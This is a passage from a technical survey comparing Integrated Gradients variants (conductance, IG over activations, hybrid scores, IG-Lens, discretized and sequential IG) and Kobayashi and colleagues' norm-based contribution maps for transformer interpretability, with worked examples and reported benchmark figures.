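Shrikumar and colleagues found that conductance had no advantage over a single gradient on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They reset a tenth of a layer's neurons to their baseline activations at once and compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the first layer, the mean error was 457.9 for conductance with ten steps and 457.3 for the gradient times the change in activation. In the second layer, the errors were 255.5 and 255.3. They advise against generalising from this result. They also chose a score before the softmax as their target to avoid saturation, and with little saturation there is little for the averaging to correct. Neither paper tested a transformer.

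### Moving the activations

The other option is to treat the hidden layer as if it were the input. Let $G$ be the part of the network above the layer, so that $F(x) = G(h(x))$, and write $h'$ for the layer's activations at the baseline. IG over activations gives unit $j$ the score

$$(h_j - h'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G\big(h' + \alpha(h - h')\big)}{\partial h_j}\,d\alpha.$$

This is ordinary IG on a smaller network, so completeness, symmetry and the other axioms hold for the hidden units. In the example, both activations equal $\alpha$ along the path, so the slope with respect to each is also $\alpha$, and each unit's attribution is $\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = 1/2$.

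This differs from conductance because the two methods take different paths between the same starting and ending activations. Chen and colleagues, who use IG on hidden layers to train more stable models, point out that the earlier layers turn the path through the inputs into a curve through the hidden layer. Here the curve consists of the points $(x, x^3)$. For a product, as in the previous section, the score of the variable on the horizontal axis is the area under the path, which is 1/4 for the cubic curve and 1/2 for the diagonal.

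Halfway along the diagonal, both units are at 1/2, but no input to this network produces those activations, because $h_2$ is 1/8 when $h_1$ is 1/2. A straight path through the activations of a real transformer may also pass through states that the model never reaches. Conductance only partly avoids this problem, because a point halfway between two token vectors is usually not the vector of any token.

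Conductance can violate the axioms at the hidden layer. The product is symmetric in $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the two units are equal at both ends of the path, so the symmetry axiom would require equal scores, but conductance gives them 1/4 and 3/4. Replacing $h_2$ with $4x(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, makes the output $h_1h_2$ 0 at both ends. Conductance then gives 2/3 to $h_1$ and −2/3 to $h_2$, although $h_2$ has the same activation at the baseline and the input and patching it would have no effect. IG over activations gives both units 0. Paths that double back in this way also caused the problem with the uniqueness theorem.

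IG over activations also takes more computation than conductance because it needs a separate path for each layer. With ten steps per layer, the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL would take 480 gradient computations, while conductance needs ten for the whole model. If the path changes only the neurons of one FF layer, and the residual stream beside them keeps its actual values, the scores add up to the effect of resetting all those neurons together, which is generally not the full difference between the two prompts.

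### Moving one unit at a time

The formula in the main text of Arora and colleagues describes yet another procedure. They run the model on the actual input $x$ and overwrite one unit $v$ with values between $v'$, its baseline activation, and $v(x)$, its actual one. With $v_\alpha = v' + \alpha(v(x) - v')$, the score is

$$(v(x) - v')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x;\, v \leftarrow v_\alpha)}{\partial v}\,d\alpha.$$

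The arrow means that $v$ takes the given value, whatever the earlier layers computed. In the example, $h_1$ goes from 0 to 1 while $h_2$ stays at 1. The slope is 1 along the whole path, so $h_1$ gets a score of 1. By the same calculation $h_2$ also gets 1, and the scores add up to 2 although the output has changed by only 1.

Completeness fails because the two scores come from two different paths. Adding up the slope of a function along one variable just recovers the change in the function, so the integral equals

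$$F(x) - F(x;\, v \leftarrow v').$$

Activation patching measures exactly this drop. Resetting either factor of a product to 0 removes the whole output, so each unit's score equals the full output. If the output were $\max(h_1, h_2)$ instead, resetting one unit would change nothing while the other stayed at 1, so both scores would be 0.

Finding them this way would also waste computation, because a single forward pass with $v$ overwritten gives the same answer without any approximation error. Arora and colleagues report using ten backward passes, which is far too few to move thousands of neurons one at a time, so their experiments presumably moved many neurons together, as in the previous subsection. The formula for "IG over activations" may not match the code, so readers may need to check which units move.

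### The hybrid

The version that has become common in work on circuits takes its gradients from one procedure and its step size from another. It moves the input, as conductance does, and averages the slope with respect to the unit along the way. Then it multiplies this average by the unit's total change:

$$\big(h_j(x) - h_j(x')\big)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m \frac{\partial F(x^{(k)})}{\partial h_j}.$$

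*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives a formula of this kind for scoring model components. Its path runs between the token embeddings of two prompts, and its sign is reversed because the score estimates the effect of a patch.

In the example, $h_1$ gets $1 \times \int_0^1 x^3\,dx = 1/4$, the same as its conductance. But $h_2$ gets $1 \times \int_0^1 x\,dx = 1/2$, so the two add up to only $3/4$ of the output.

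| Method | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| IG over activations, both units moving | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| IG over activations, one unit moving | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hybrid | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) helps explain the missing quarter by treating both the hybrid and conductance as weighted sums of the same gradients. Conductance weights each gradient by the unit's change at that step, while the hybrid weights them all equally. Over the first half of the path, $h_2$ rises from 0 to 1/8, and over the second half it covers the remaining 7/8. The gradient with respect to $h_2$ averages 1/4 in the first half and 3/4 in the second. Equal weights give 1/2. Weights of 1/8 and 7/8 give 11/16, which approaches 3/4 as the steps get finer.

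Conductance is the average of slope times speed along the path, where speed is $dh_j/d\alpha$. The hybrid is the average slope times the average speed, so conductance minus the hybrid is the covariance of slope and speed. This covariance is zero for $h_1$, whose speed is constant, and 1/4 for $h_2$, whose speed and slope increase together.

The hybrid's error comes from the uneven rate at which the units change, not from the curve of the path through the hidden layer. If both units equal $x^2$, they move along a straight diagonal, and conductance and IG over activations both give each unit 1/2. The hybrid gives each unit 1/3 because both change slowly at first and faster later.

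On the other hand, the hybrid always gives 0 to a unit whose activation is the same at the start and end of the path. This is the right answer for predicting the effect of a patch, but conductance can give such a unit a nonzero score, as the detour example showed.

### Does the choice matter in practice?

In an appendix on these variants, Arora and colleagues describe conductance as arguably the most principled way to apply IG inside a network, and regret that recent benchmarks don't use it. They call the hybrid "misspecified", though a reasonable approximation if the unit moves at a fairly constant speed. IG over activations, in their description, pretends that the unit is an input variable. (The appendix leaves out the factor $1/n$, for $n$ steps, from its formulas for the last two. The main text includes it for IG over activations, and a constant factor would not change the ranking of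 the units anyway.)

The preference for conductance makes sense if the aim is to split up the input scores, since conductance does that exactly. The case for it is less clear for someone who starts from the hidden layer and wants the axioms to hold there.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of the hybrid and calls its formula "technically mathematically incorrect". But the paper adds that the hybrid and conductance seem to agree strongly on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well a method finds the parts of a model that matter for a task. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and the tasks include arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The paper explains the agreement by arguing that activations in transformer language models change by similar amounts at each step as the input moves from one prompt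 to the other.

If the agreement holds up, replacing the hybrid with conductance would change little in the many results that rest on it, at least for similar tasks. The explanation is only one of several, though. The covariance can be small because the slope hardly changes, or because slope and speed vary independently. Errors may also cancel. The benchmark's standard units are large, such as a whole attention head or FF layer, and their scores combine many coordinates and prompts. Single neurons could disagree much more. The benchmark also compares prompts that differ in a few words, and a path from a zero vector to a prompt might well be less even.

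The agreement between conductance and the hybrid is also not evidence that either method is right. Both use the same gradients at the same points, so if those gradients misrepresent what a unit does, both scores will be wrong in similar ways. The agreement does not extend to IG over activations, which takes its gradients at different points. On the same benchmark, Arora, Wu and colleagues list equal scores for IG over activations and the hybrid on arithmetic, but quite different scores on science questions.

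Checking this on a new model takes little extra compute. Software that computes the hybrid already runs the model at every point on the path, so it only has to save the activations too to produce both scores.

### IG-Lens: dividing a probability among layers

The methods so far divide a change among units, but *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) divides it among layers to find between which layers the model produces the probability of a chosen token. It starts from the logit lens, which Geva and colleagues used to read an intermediate vector as if it were the model's last. We write $f(r)$ for the resulting probability of the token, where $r$ is the residual stream vector at one position.

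Nguyen picks some layers, always including the final one, and writes $r_1, \dots, r_k$ for the vectors after them. The starting point $r_0$ is a baseline, an average of the hidden vectors over the sequence. Straight segments join each vector to the next, and the score of a layer is the IG total for the segment that ends there:

$$S_j = \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(r_{j-1} + \alpha(r_j - r_{j-1})\big)\cdot(r_j - r_{j-1})\,d\alpha.$$

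The dot product adds up the scores of all $d$ coordinates. By completeness, the total for a segment is the difference between its ends, $S_j = f(r_j) - f(r_{j-1})$. When we add up the segments, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

$$\sum_{j=1}^k S_j = \big(f(r_1) - f(r_0)\big) + \big(f(r_2) - f(r_1)\big) + \dots + \big(f(r_k) - f(r_{k-1})\big) = f(r_k) - f(r_0).$$

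The layer scores form a telescoping sum, which adds up exactly to the change in probability from the baseline to the final layer.

The proof also shows that IG contributes little here, because each score is the logit lens probability at one chosen layer minus the probability at the previous chosen layer. Any other path between the two vectors would give the same number. Nguyen's default procedure therefore computes no gradients. It adds up the observed changes in $f$ along each segment, and the sum equals that difference whatever the number of steps. IG would add information only if it also divided each segment's total among the coordinates of the vector, or among the heads and neurons that wrote to it.

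Nguyen presents the method as an advance on the logit lens, which gives the probability at each layer rather than the change between layers, and on methods that divide the logit rather than the probability. The first difference is minor, because subtracting the logit lens probabilities of successive layers gives the change. The second matters more, because the softmax makes probabilities hard to split among components.

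Dhamdhere and colleagues define conductance with a single baseline at the input, and the scores within any one complete layer add up to the total change. Conductance can't divide that total among layers, because each layer already accounts for all of it. Nguyen also says that conductance gives each layer its own baseline, so that its scores don't add up to the total, but this doesn't match the definition by Dhamdhere and colleagues.

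The experiments are mostly checks of the arithmetic. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct the scores add up to the change in probability to within rounding error, with four steps as with 64. The gradient-based version comes close only as the number of steps grows. Nguyen illustrates the method with one prompt, "What is the capital of Vietnam?", and the answer "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." The tokeniser splits the city's name into "H" and "anoi". For four of the answer's tokens, the shares are as follows, with the last column worked out from the totals:

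| Token | Baseline to layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.959 | 0.033 | −0.081 | 0.080 | 0.009 |
| is | 0.029 | 0.753 | 0.188 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| H | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.704 | 0.277 |
| anoi | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.590 |

The word "capital", which the model can copy from the question, is readable by layer 12, while the name of the city is readable only near the top. The negative share at layer 14 means that the readable probability of "capital" dropped there before recovering. But the first segment covers everything up to layer 12, so the table doesn't show whether "capital" became readable at layer 12 or at layer 5. Nguyen acknowledges that the scores depend on which layers the user picks. To test whether the method is informative about the model, he proposes checking whether ablating the layer where a token's probability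 appears hurts the prediction more than ablating other layers. He leaves the outcome open, so for now the method has one example and no causal evidence to support it.

A larger problem is that the function $f$ contains the final normalisation, the unembedding and the softmax, but no attention or feed-forward layers. It therefore measures only what the unembedding could read from a vector immediately, and ignores what later layers would do with it. On the Tokyo prompt, IG-Lens scores the vector at "of". If the account by Geva and colleagues is right, the layers whose heads copy the country to that position would get the credit for "Japan", and the early FF layers that supplied it at "Tokyo" would get none. The same happens within a single position if one layer writes information in a form that the unembedding can't read and a later FF layer converts it into a readable form.

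Nguyen accepts this limitation to get an exact sum, and advises readers who want a layer's full causal effect to use another method. The scores are a reasonable way to tell when a prediction becomes readable. Conductance and IG over activations may have other faults, but they do take their gradients through the attention and FF layers above the unit.

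## How the baseline, the path and the target change the scores

For every variant of IG, the scores also depend on the baseline, the path and the target. For the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the score of $x$ at 2 is 1 with a baseline of 0. With a baseline of 1 it is 0, because $f$ is flat from 1 to 2. Both scores are correct and satisfy completeness, but each measures the change in $f$ from a different starting value of $x$.

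### What counts as absence

A baseline usually stands for missing information. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) explain that this is awkward because a network's input always has some value, whereas a player in the games behind the theory of IG can stay out. Their example is a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. A blood sugar of 0 would be fatal, so it doesn't mean that information is missing. Yet with a baseline of 0, a patient with that reading would get a score of 0 for blood sugar, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is 0. Likewise, a black baseline gives every black pixel in an image of a killer whale a score of 0.

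For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero vector as the baseline. They admit that it doesn't correspond to any valid text, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so the zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word. Zero has a clearer meaning for an FF neuron, because a neuron with zero activation adds nothing to the residual stream.

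A baseline of zero embeddings makes the integral harder to approximate in a model such as Llama, which adds no position vector to its token embeddings. Llama's normalisation divides a vector by its overall size, so scaling the vector down barely changes the result until the vector is so small that a constant in the denominator dominates. On the path from zero to the input, the first attention layer therefore receives almost the same normalised vectors except near the baseline. Most of the change in its output happens there, and evenly spaced points can miss much of it. The smaller the constant is relative to the embeddings, the closer to the baseline this change occurs.

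BERT and similar models have two special tokens that can serve as alternative baselines. Padding tokens fill up short texts, and mask tokens replace the words that the model must guess in training. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, prefers the mask because training has taught the model to treat it as a stand-in for any word, while the padding vector is untrained and might lie close to some word. This is a good argument for masking one word, but a weaker one for masking a whole sentence, which BERT doesn't see in training. GPT-2 has no mask token. For such models, Enguehard suggests padding, and Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, suggest padding or the zero vector, but the model hasn't learned to treat either as a stand-in for any word.

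A mean activation, used as a baseline, represents the absence of anything specific to the prompt. This suits internal units, because later layers may depend on a unit's usual level. But the mean can be a value the unit never takes. For example, a neuron that is at 0 on half of all prompts and at 10 on the rest has a mean of 5. Sturmfels and colleagues describe drawing many baselines from a distribution instead and averaging the scores. The result can differ from the score for the average baseline. For $f$ at $x = 2$, baselines of 0 and 2 give scores of 1 and 0, which average 1/2, while their mean, 1, gives a score of 0. Averaging the scores avoids relying on a single unusual baseline, but the user still has to choose the distribution.

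A counterfactual input is the most specific baseline. With "Paris is the capital of" as the baseline for the Tokyo prompt, only the vector for the city differs, so all other input tokens get exactly 0. The word "capital" gets no credit even though the model could not answer without it. This baseline is therefore a poor way to find out which words the model needs, but it suits the kind of question most circuit searches are designed to answer, such as why the model answers "Japan" and not "France".

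### Points that no text produces

With a straight path, Integrated Gradients averages gradients at points between two token vectors, or between two activations, that may never occur when the model processes real text. Training did nothing to make the model behave sensibly at such points. For instance, an activation halfway between those for Tokyo and Paris may not represent any city, and later layers may respond to it differently from how they respond to either city's activation.

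Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replaced the straight path with one that stays closer to real words. Discretized IG (DIG) starts at the input word and works back towards a padding baseline:

1. Find the current word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
2. Pick one of them as an anchor. The "greedy" version picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment in step 3. Another version picks the one with the most coordinates already between the current word and the baseline.
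3. Keep the anchor's coordinates that lie between the current word and the baseline. Set each of the others to the current word's value, moved a fraction $1/m$ of the way to the baseline, where $m$ is the number of points. The adjusted vector is the next point on the path.
4. Repeat with the anchor as the current word.

The method then multiplies the slope at each point by the change in each coordinate from one point to the next, and adds up the products. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, greedy DIG reduced the average distance between a path point and the nearest real word from 0.344 to 0.229, so the path points were still some distance from real words on average.

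Sanyal and Ren tested DIG on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, each trained to classify film reviews from three datasets as positive or negative. They report that DIG did better than IG and other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. One of their measures, comprehensiveness, is how far the probability of the predicted class falls when the 20% of words with the highest scores are deleted. People also ranked DIG's explanations above IG's, though this shows only that they found DIG's more convincing.

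The reason DIG did better is less clear. In one test, Sanyal and Ren picked anchors at random from the whole vocabulary. With DistilBERT on IMDB reviews, this alone achieved about 90% of DIG's improvement over IG on a measure based on the log probability of the predicted class. They conclude that staying near any word helps. But distance to the nearest word correlated only weakly with performance (0.32 on average), and they don't claim that one causes the other.

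Enguehard saw a different problem. IG moves all words at once, so the half-way sentence may mean something else or nothing. Sequential IG (SIG) moves one word at a time. For word $i$, the baseline $\bar{x}^i$ is the original sentence with only that word masked:

$$\mathrm{SIG}_{ij} = (x_{ij} - \bar{x}^i_{ij})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x}^i + \alpha(x - \bar{x}^i)\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\,d\alpha, \qquad \sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij} = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i),$$

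where $j$ runs over the coordinates of the word's vector. SIG then divides all the word scores by a common norm, which doesn't affect their order.

A word's score is the drop in output from masking it, as the equation on the right shows. A single forward pass gives the same number without gradients, as with the formula that moves one hidden unit at a time. SIG instead needs a full path for every word, and Enguehard reports that 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days on BERT with one graphics card. SIG also shares the weakness of single ablations when two words are redundant.

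Uniform Discretized IG (UDIG), by Sinha Roy and Kundu, combines the straight path with DIG. It places equally spaced points on the straight line, looks for words near each point, and chooses and adjusts an anchor as DIG does. This keeps the path close to the line. UDIG also uses the mask token instead of the padding token as its baseline. The table gives comprehensiveness scores on DistilBERT (higher is better). The last row comes from Sinha Roy and Kundu, and the others come from Enguehard.

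| Method | Baseline token | SST2 | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | padding | 0.251 | 0.186 | 0.208 |
| IG | mask | 0.445 | 0.534 | 0.341 |
| DIG | padding | 0.310 | 0.297 | 0.257 |
| DIG | mask | 0.384 | 0.304 | 0.273 |
| SIG | padding | 0.466 | 0.585 | 0.378 |
| SIG | mask | 0.473 | 0.564 | 0.331 |
| UDIG | mask | 0.389 | 0.365 | 0.273 |

Changing IG's baseline token mattered more than replacing its path with DIG's. With the mask token as the baseline, plain IG beats DIG on all three datasets. Enguehard takes this as evidence against the idea that the gaps between words are an important problem.

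The case for UDIG looks weak too. Sinha Roy and Kundu report that it beats IG almost everywhere, but their IG figures for SST2 are identical to those that Sanyal and Ren published with the padding baseline, so the comparison changes both the path and the baseline. Enguehard's scores for IG with the mask baseline are higher than UDIG's on all three datasets, both here and on BERT. The two papers used different samples of IMDB reviews, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, the results give little support to the claim on Bau Lab's course page that UDIG is the most accurate gradient method.

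SIG's good results are partly due to the test's similarity to the method. SIG scores words by the effect of masking them, so it should do well on a test that deletes the top-scoring words. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) use a more independent test in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They train classifiers on data with planted shortcut words, so they know in advance which words should score highest.

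The experiments with DIG, SIG and UDIG all used BERT-style classifiers, so they are mostly of historical interest to anyone studying Llama. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) tested IG more recently in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, but they also used older models, the translation systems Marian-MT and mBART. They fed attribution scores from these models into the attention of a smaller student model and measured how much its translations improved. IG scores helped less, and less consistently, than attention weights did. But the test may favour scores that resemble attention, since the student receives them through its attention layers.

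### Logit, probability or logit difference

Suppose a model knows only two tokens, "Japan" and "China", and both have a logit of 0 at the baseline. Head A adds 4 to both logits, and head B adds 4 to "Japan" only. IG then gives:

| Target | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Japan" | 4 | 4 |
| Logit difference, "Japan" minus "China" | 0 | 4 |
| Probability of "Japan" | 0 | 0.48 |

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so head A has no effect on the prediction, but it scores as high as head B when the target is the logit. With a real vocabulary, head A might matter if it raised the logits of all country names equally, because "Japan" would become more probable and words such as "the" less probable. Using the probability as the target would capture this effect, while the logit difference would still give head A a score of 0. That score is a fault if the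 question is why the model names a country, but not if the question is why it names Japan rather than another country.

Probability has its own problem as a target, because it saturates. The slope of a token's probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Suppose that, along the path, one neuron raises the lead of "Japan" over "China" from 0 to 5, and then another raises it from 5 to 10. With the logit difference as the target, each neuron gets a score of 5. With the probability of "Japan" as the target, the first gets 0.493 and the second gets 0.007, because the probability is already 0.993 before the second neuron acts.

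IG's result is correct here, since the second neuron does add little to the probability, but a researcher looking for the units that compute the answer would probably want both neurons. The slope is also close to 0 when $p$ is close to 0, so with a large vocabulary the credit goes mainly to units that change while the answer is becoming more likely than the other tokens. Using the log probability solves the problem only for small $p$, because its slope is $1 - p$, which is still close to 0 when $p$ is close to 1.

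The target also affects which baselines are suitable. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline where the output is near zero, so that the scores divide up the prediction itself. Zero has a clear meaning for their target, which lies between 0 and 1, but not for a logit, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the prediction unchanged. Sinha Roy and Kundu support the mask baseline by reporting that, for 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 with masks and 1.12 with padding. These are presumably logits, since a probability cannot exceed 1. If so, an output near 0 would show that the model is undecided only if the other class also had a logit near 0.

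### From a vector of scores to one number

IG gives a token one score for each coordinate of its vector. These invented examples with three coordinates show how much the method of combining them matters:

| Coordinate scores | Sum | Absolute value of the sum | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −3, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.27 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.69 |
| −1, −0.5, −0.5 | −2 | 2 | 1.22 |

The sum keeps completeness and the sign, but it hides large effects that cancel, as in the top row. The norm shows these effects and ranks the token in that row first, but it loses the sign, and the norms of different tokens don't add up to the change in the target. Sturmfels and colleagues plot the absolute value of the sum over an image's colour channels. This works for finding influential pixels, but it makes a token that strongly opposes the answer look as if it strongly supports it.

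For token vectors, summing the scores over dimensions is usually better than taking their norm. The sum equals the dot product of the average gradient and the change in the vector, so it stays the same if we rotate the axes of the embedding space and adjust the model's weights to match. The norm can change. This argument doesn't apply to FF neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Cancellation between two neurons may be part of the mechanism, and a sum over the layer would hide it.

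Positive and negative scores can also cancel when averaged over prompts. A head that raises the target on half the prompts and lowers it on the rest can have an average score of 0, so researchers should say whether they took absolute values before or after averaging.

### Numerical error and the completeness gap

The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of the computed scores and the actual change in the target. *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients* (Makino, Asazuma and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap as a percentage of the actual change, using 100 texts for each combination of four BERT and RoBERTa models and three text classification datasets.

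For the large BERT model on news articles, more than 60 texts reached a gap of 5% or less within 100 steps, and 98 did so within 1,000. In the other combinations, between 95 and 100 texts did so within 1,000 steps. But a few texts had much larger gaps, some above 700% even with 5,000 steps. The percentage can exaggerate these cases, because a small gap becomes a large percentage when the target barely changes between the baseline and the input.

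Adding steps did not always reduce the error. On one text, the error was largest at 270 steps and smallest at 870. Makino and colleagues explain this by plotting the gradient along the path. The gradient is close to 0 for most of the path, with sharp spikes at places that differ between texts. If the sampled points fall between the spikes, the sum leaves them out, and if a point lands on a spike, that spike can get too much weight. The resulting errors fell mainly on a few words, so they could change which words look important.

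Makino and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps for each text until the error settles. They define the ideal number of steps as the first at which the gap falls below 5%, but stopping there is less safe because a gap that fluctuates can be small by chance. Singhi and Swain (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, choose the sample points more carefully instead of adding more, and report cutting the computation by a factor of up to four.

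Curved paths make the check harder to pass. Adding points to DIG lengthens its path, and Sanyal and Ren found that the gap then grows. Inserting midpoints between the existing points reduces it. Sinha Roy and Kundu also inserted midpoints, but still report median gaps of 15% to 31% for UDIG and 30% to 110% for DIG. With gaps this large, the scores poorly approximate even the quantities the methods define.

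A small gap is weak evidence that the scores are useful. Even if no errors cancel, completeness holds for any baseline and any path, however strange the points on it. Narrowing the gap may also make little practical difference. When Enguehard increased the steps for IG on BERT from 50 to 250, the average gap fell from 0.304 to 0.055, but comprehensiveness rose only from 0.345 to 0.352.

A large gap can come from the method's design as well as from numerical error. SIG had an average gap of 4.82 in the same experiment because it gives each word its own baseline, so its scores are not designed to add up to the total. Scores from the hybrid method and from IG over the neurons of a single FF layer can also fail to add up to the full change in the target, even with exact integrals.

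## How each layer mixes information between tokens: Kobayashi et al.

Kobayashi and colleagues divide each output vector of a layer into contributions from the layer's input vectors, whereas most attribution methods divide up a single number, such as the logit of "Japan". They present the result as a contribution map, a table with a row for each output position and a column for each input position. They use IG for only one step, the activation function of the feed-forward (FF) layer. The rest is norm-based analysis, which the same group developed in two earlier papers on attention, so the maps depend on choices made in that work as well as on IG.

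### Attention weights and the vectors they multiply

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) point out that an attention head's output depends on the vectors being weighted as well as on the attention weights, which are what people usually look at. Position $j$ contributes the vector $A_{ij}f(x_j)$ to a head's output at position $i$, where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the value vector at $j$ after the matrix $W_O$ has mapped it back to $d$ dimensions. They measure the size of this contribution by its norm (length). Suppose a head has a weight of 0.70 on "Tokyo" and 0.15 on "capital", but $f$ gives a vector of length 1 for "Tokyo" and 10 for "capital". The contributions then have lengths 0.7 and 1.5, so "capital" contributes more despite its smaller weight.

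In BERT-base, weights and vector lengths are often inversely related. Earlier researchers had noticed that many heads put very large weights on the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, and guessed that this happens when there is no useful information to collect. On 992 Wikipedia passages, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's transformed vectors tend to be short where its weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary tokens). This supports the guess, because a head's weights must add up to 1, but the head can still add almost nothing to the residual stream if most of its weight is on a short vector.

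Common words also have shorter transformed vectors than rare words. A word's frequency rank had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with the attention weight.

These results show that weights and lengths differ, but not which is the better measure. To compare them against an outside standard, Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) trained German-to-English translation models and used the attention between the two languages to guess which German word corresponds to which English word. In the best layer, the guesses had an error rate of 25.0% with lengths and 29.8% with weights, averaged over five training runs. Two dedicated alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

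Lengths did not always identify the best layer for alignment, though. The layer with the largest contributions was the best for aligning the English word the model had just read, but for the word the model was about to produce, that layer had an error rate of 83.0%, against 41.4% for the best layer.

Kobayashi and colleagues also fault plain gradients for ignoring the size of $f(x_j)$, as attention weights do. In a weighted sum, the slope of the output with respect to $f(x_j)$ is just the weight $A_{ij}$. Methods that multiply the slope by the change in the variable, such as gradient times input and IG, take the size into account.

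### Adding the residual connection and normalisation

Attention is only one source of a position's new vector, because the residual connection also carries the old vector forward. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, therefore extended the analysis to the whole attention block. The residual connection is easy to include because it only adds position $i$'s own vector.

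Layer normalisation takes more care. Let its input be a sum of vectors, $y = \sum_j y_j$. Then

$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_j \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta.$$

Here $m$ is the mean of a vector's coordinates, $s$ is their standard deviation, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the mean splits exactly across the parts. The standard deviation does not, so the formula divides every part by the standard deviation of the full vector.

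The parts still add up to the right output, so in this sense the decomposition is exact. But removing token $j$ would change the standard deviation, and therefore the contributions of all the other tokens, so the length of a part does not measure the effect of removing it.

To summarise each map, Kobayashi and colleagues define a mixing ratio. They add up the vectors that come from other positions, take the length of the total, and compare it with the length of what comes from the position itself:

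$$r_i = \frac{\|\text{part from other positions}\|}{\|\text{part from other positions}\| + \|\text{part from position } i\|}.$$

Its average over all tokens and layers depends heavily on what the calculation includes:

| Included in the calculation | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention, with lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention and residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
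| Attention, residual connection and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The ratio is much lower than 50% because attention produces shorter vectors than the ones that bypass it. The learned scale $\gamma$ lowers it slightly further. Earlier work had assumed that attention and the residual connection contribute equally, which would put the ratio just below 50%. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the low ratio explains why other researchers could remove or overwrite many attention heads with little damage.

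Context can matter a lot to the final vectors even if the ratio in each block is low. If 81.2% of a vector survived each attention block of BERT-base, only about 8% would survive all twelve, though this is a rough guide because lengths don't really multiply like this. The low ratio may also reflect how these models are trained. Most of BERT's input tokens are unmasked, and it learns to reproduce them, which favours keeping them recognisable. GPT-2 is trained to predict the next token at each position, and the 2021 paper did not study models of that kind.

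In the middle and late layers of BERT-base, the ratio was 19% to 30% for mask tokens and 15% to 20% overall. This difference makes sense because the model can fill in mask tokens only from context. In BERT-base and BERT-large, common words also took in more context than rare ones, but this pattern was absent or reversed in the smaller models.

### Splitting the feed-forward layer

The FF layer processes each position separately, so it can't bring in information from other tokens. But its input at "of" may already contain a part from "Tokyo" and a part from "capital", and the layer can enlarge one and shrink the other. A contribution map computed only up to the attention block doesn't include this effect.

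The two matrices in the FF layer can be applied to each part separately, because multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each part and adding the results. The activation function $g$ between them can't, since $g(a + b)$ is generally not $g(a) + g(b)$. Kobayashi and colleagues use IG to handle this step. For each neuron, they treat the parts as the variables and the activation as the target.

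Write $p_j$ for the part of a neuron's input that comes from token $j$, and $s$ for the sum of all parts. The target is $g(p_1 + \dots + p_n)$, and the baseline is zero for every part. At the point $\alpha$ on the path, each part is $\alpha p_j$ and their sum is $\alpha s$, so the slope with respect to every part is $g'(\alpha s)$. The score of token $j$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = p_j\int_0^1 g'(\alpha s)\,d\alpha = p_j\,\frac{g(s) - g(0)}{s} = p_j\,\frac{g(s)}{s}.$$

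The last step uses $g(0) = 0$, which holds for the usual activation functions. If $s$ is 0, the score is $p_j\,g'(0)$. Kobayashi and colleagues compute the integral numerically, but a single division gives the same answer.

BERT and GPT-2 use an activation function called GELU, which multiplies its input by $\Phi(s)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $s$. With parts of 2.0, −1.5 and 0.5, the sum is 1 and the activation is $\Phi(1) \approx 0.84$. The table compares the IG shares with the result of applying GELU to each part separately, and with the Shapley value (entries are rounded):

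| Part | GELU of the part alone | IG share | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.95 | 1.68 | 1.42 |
| −1.5 | −0.10 | −1.26 | −0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
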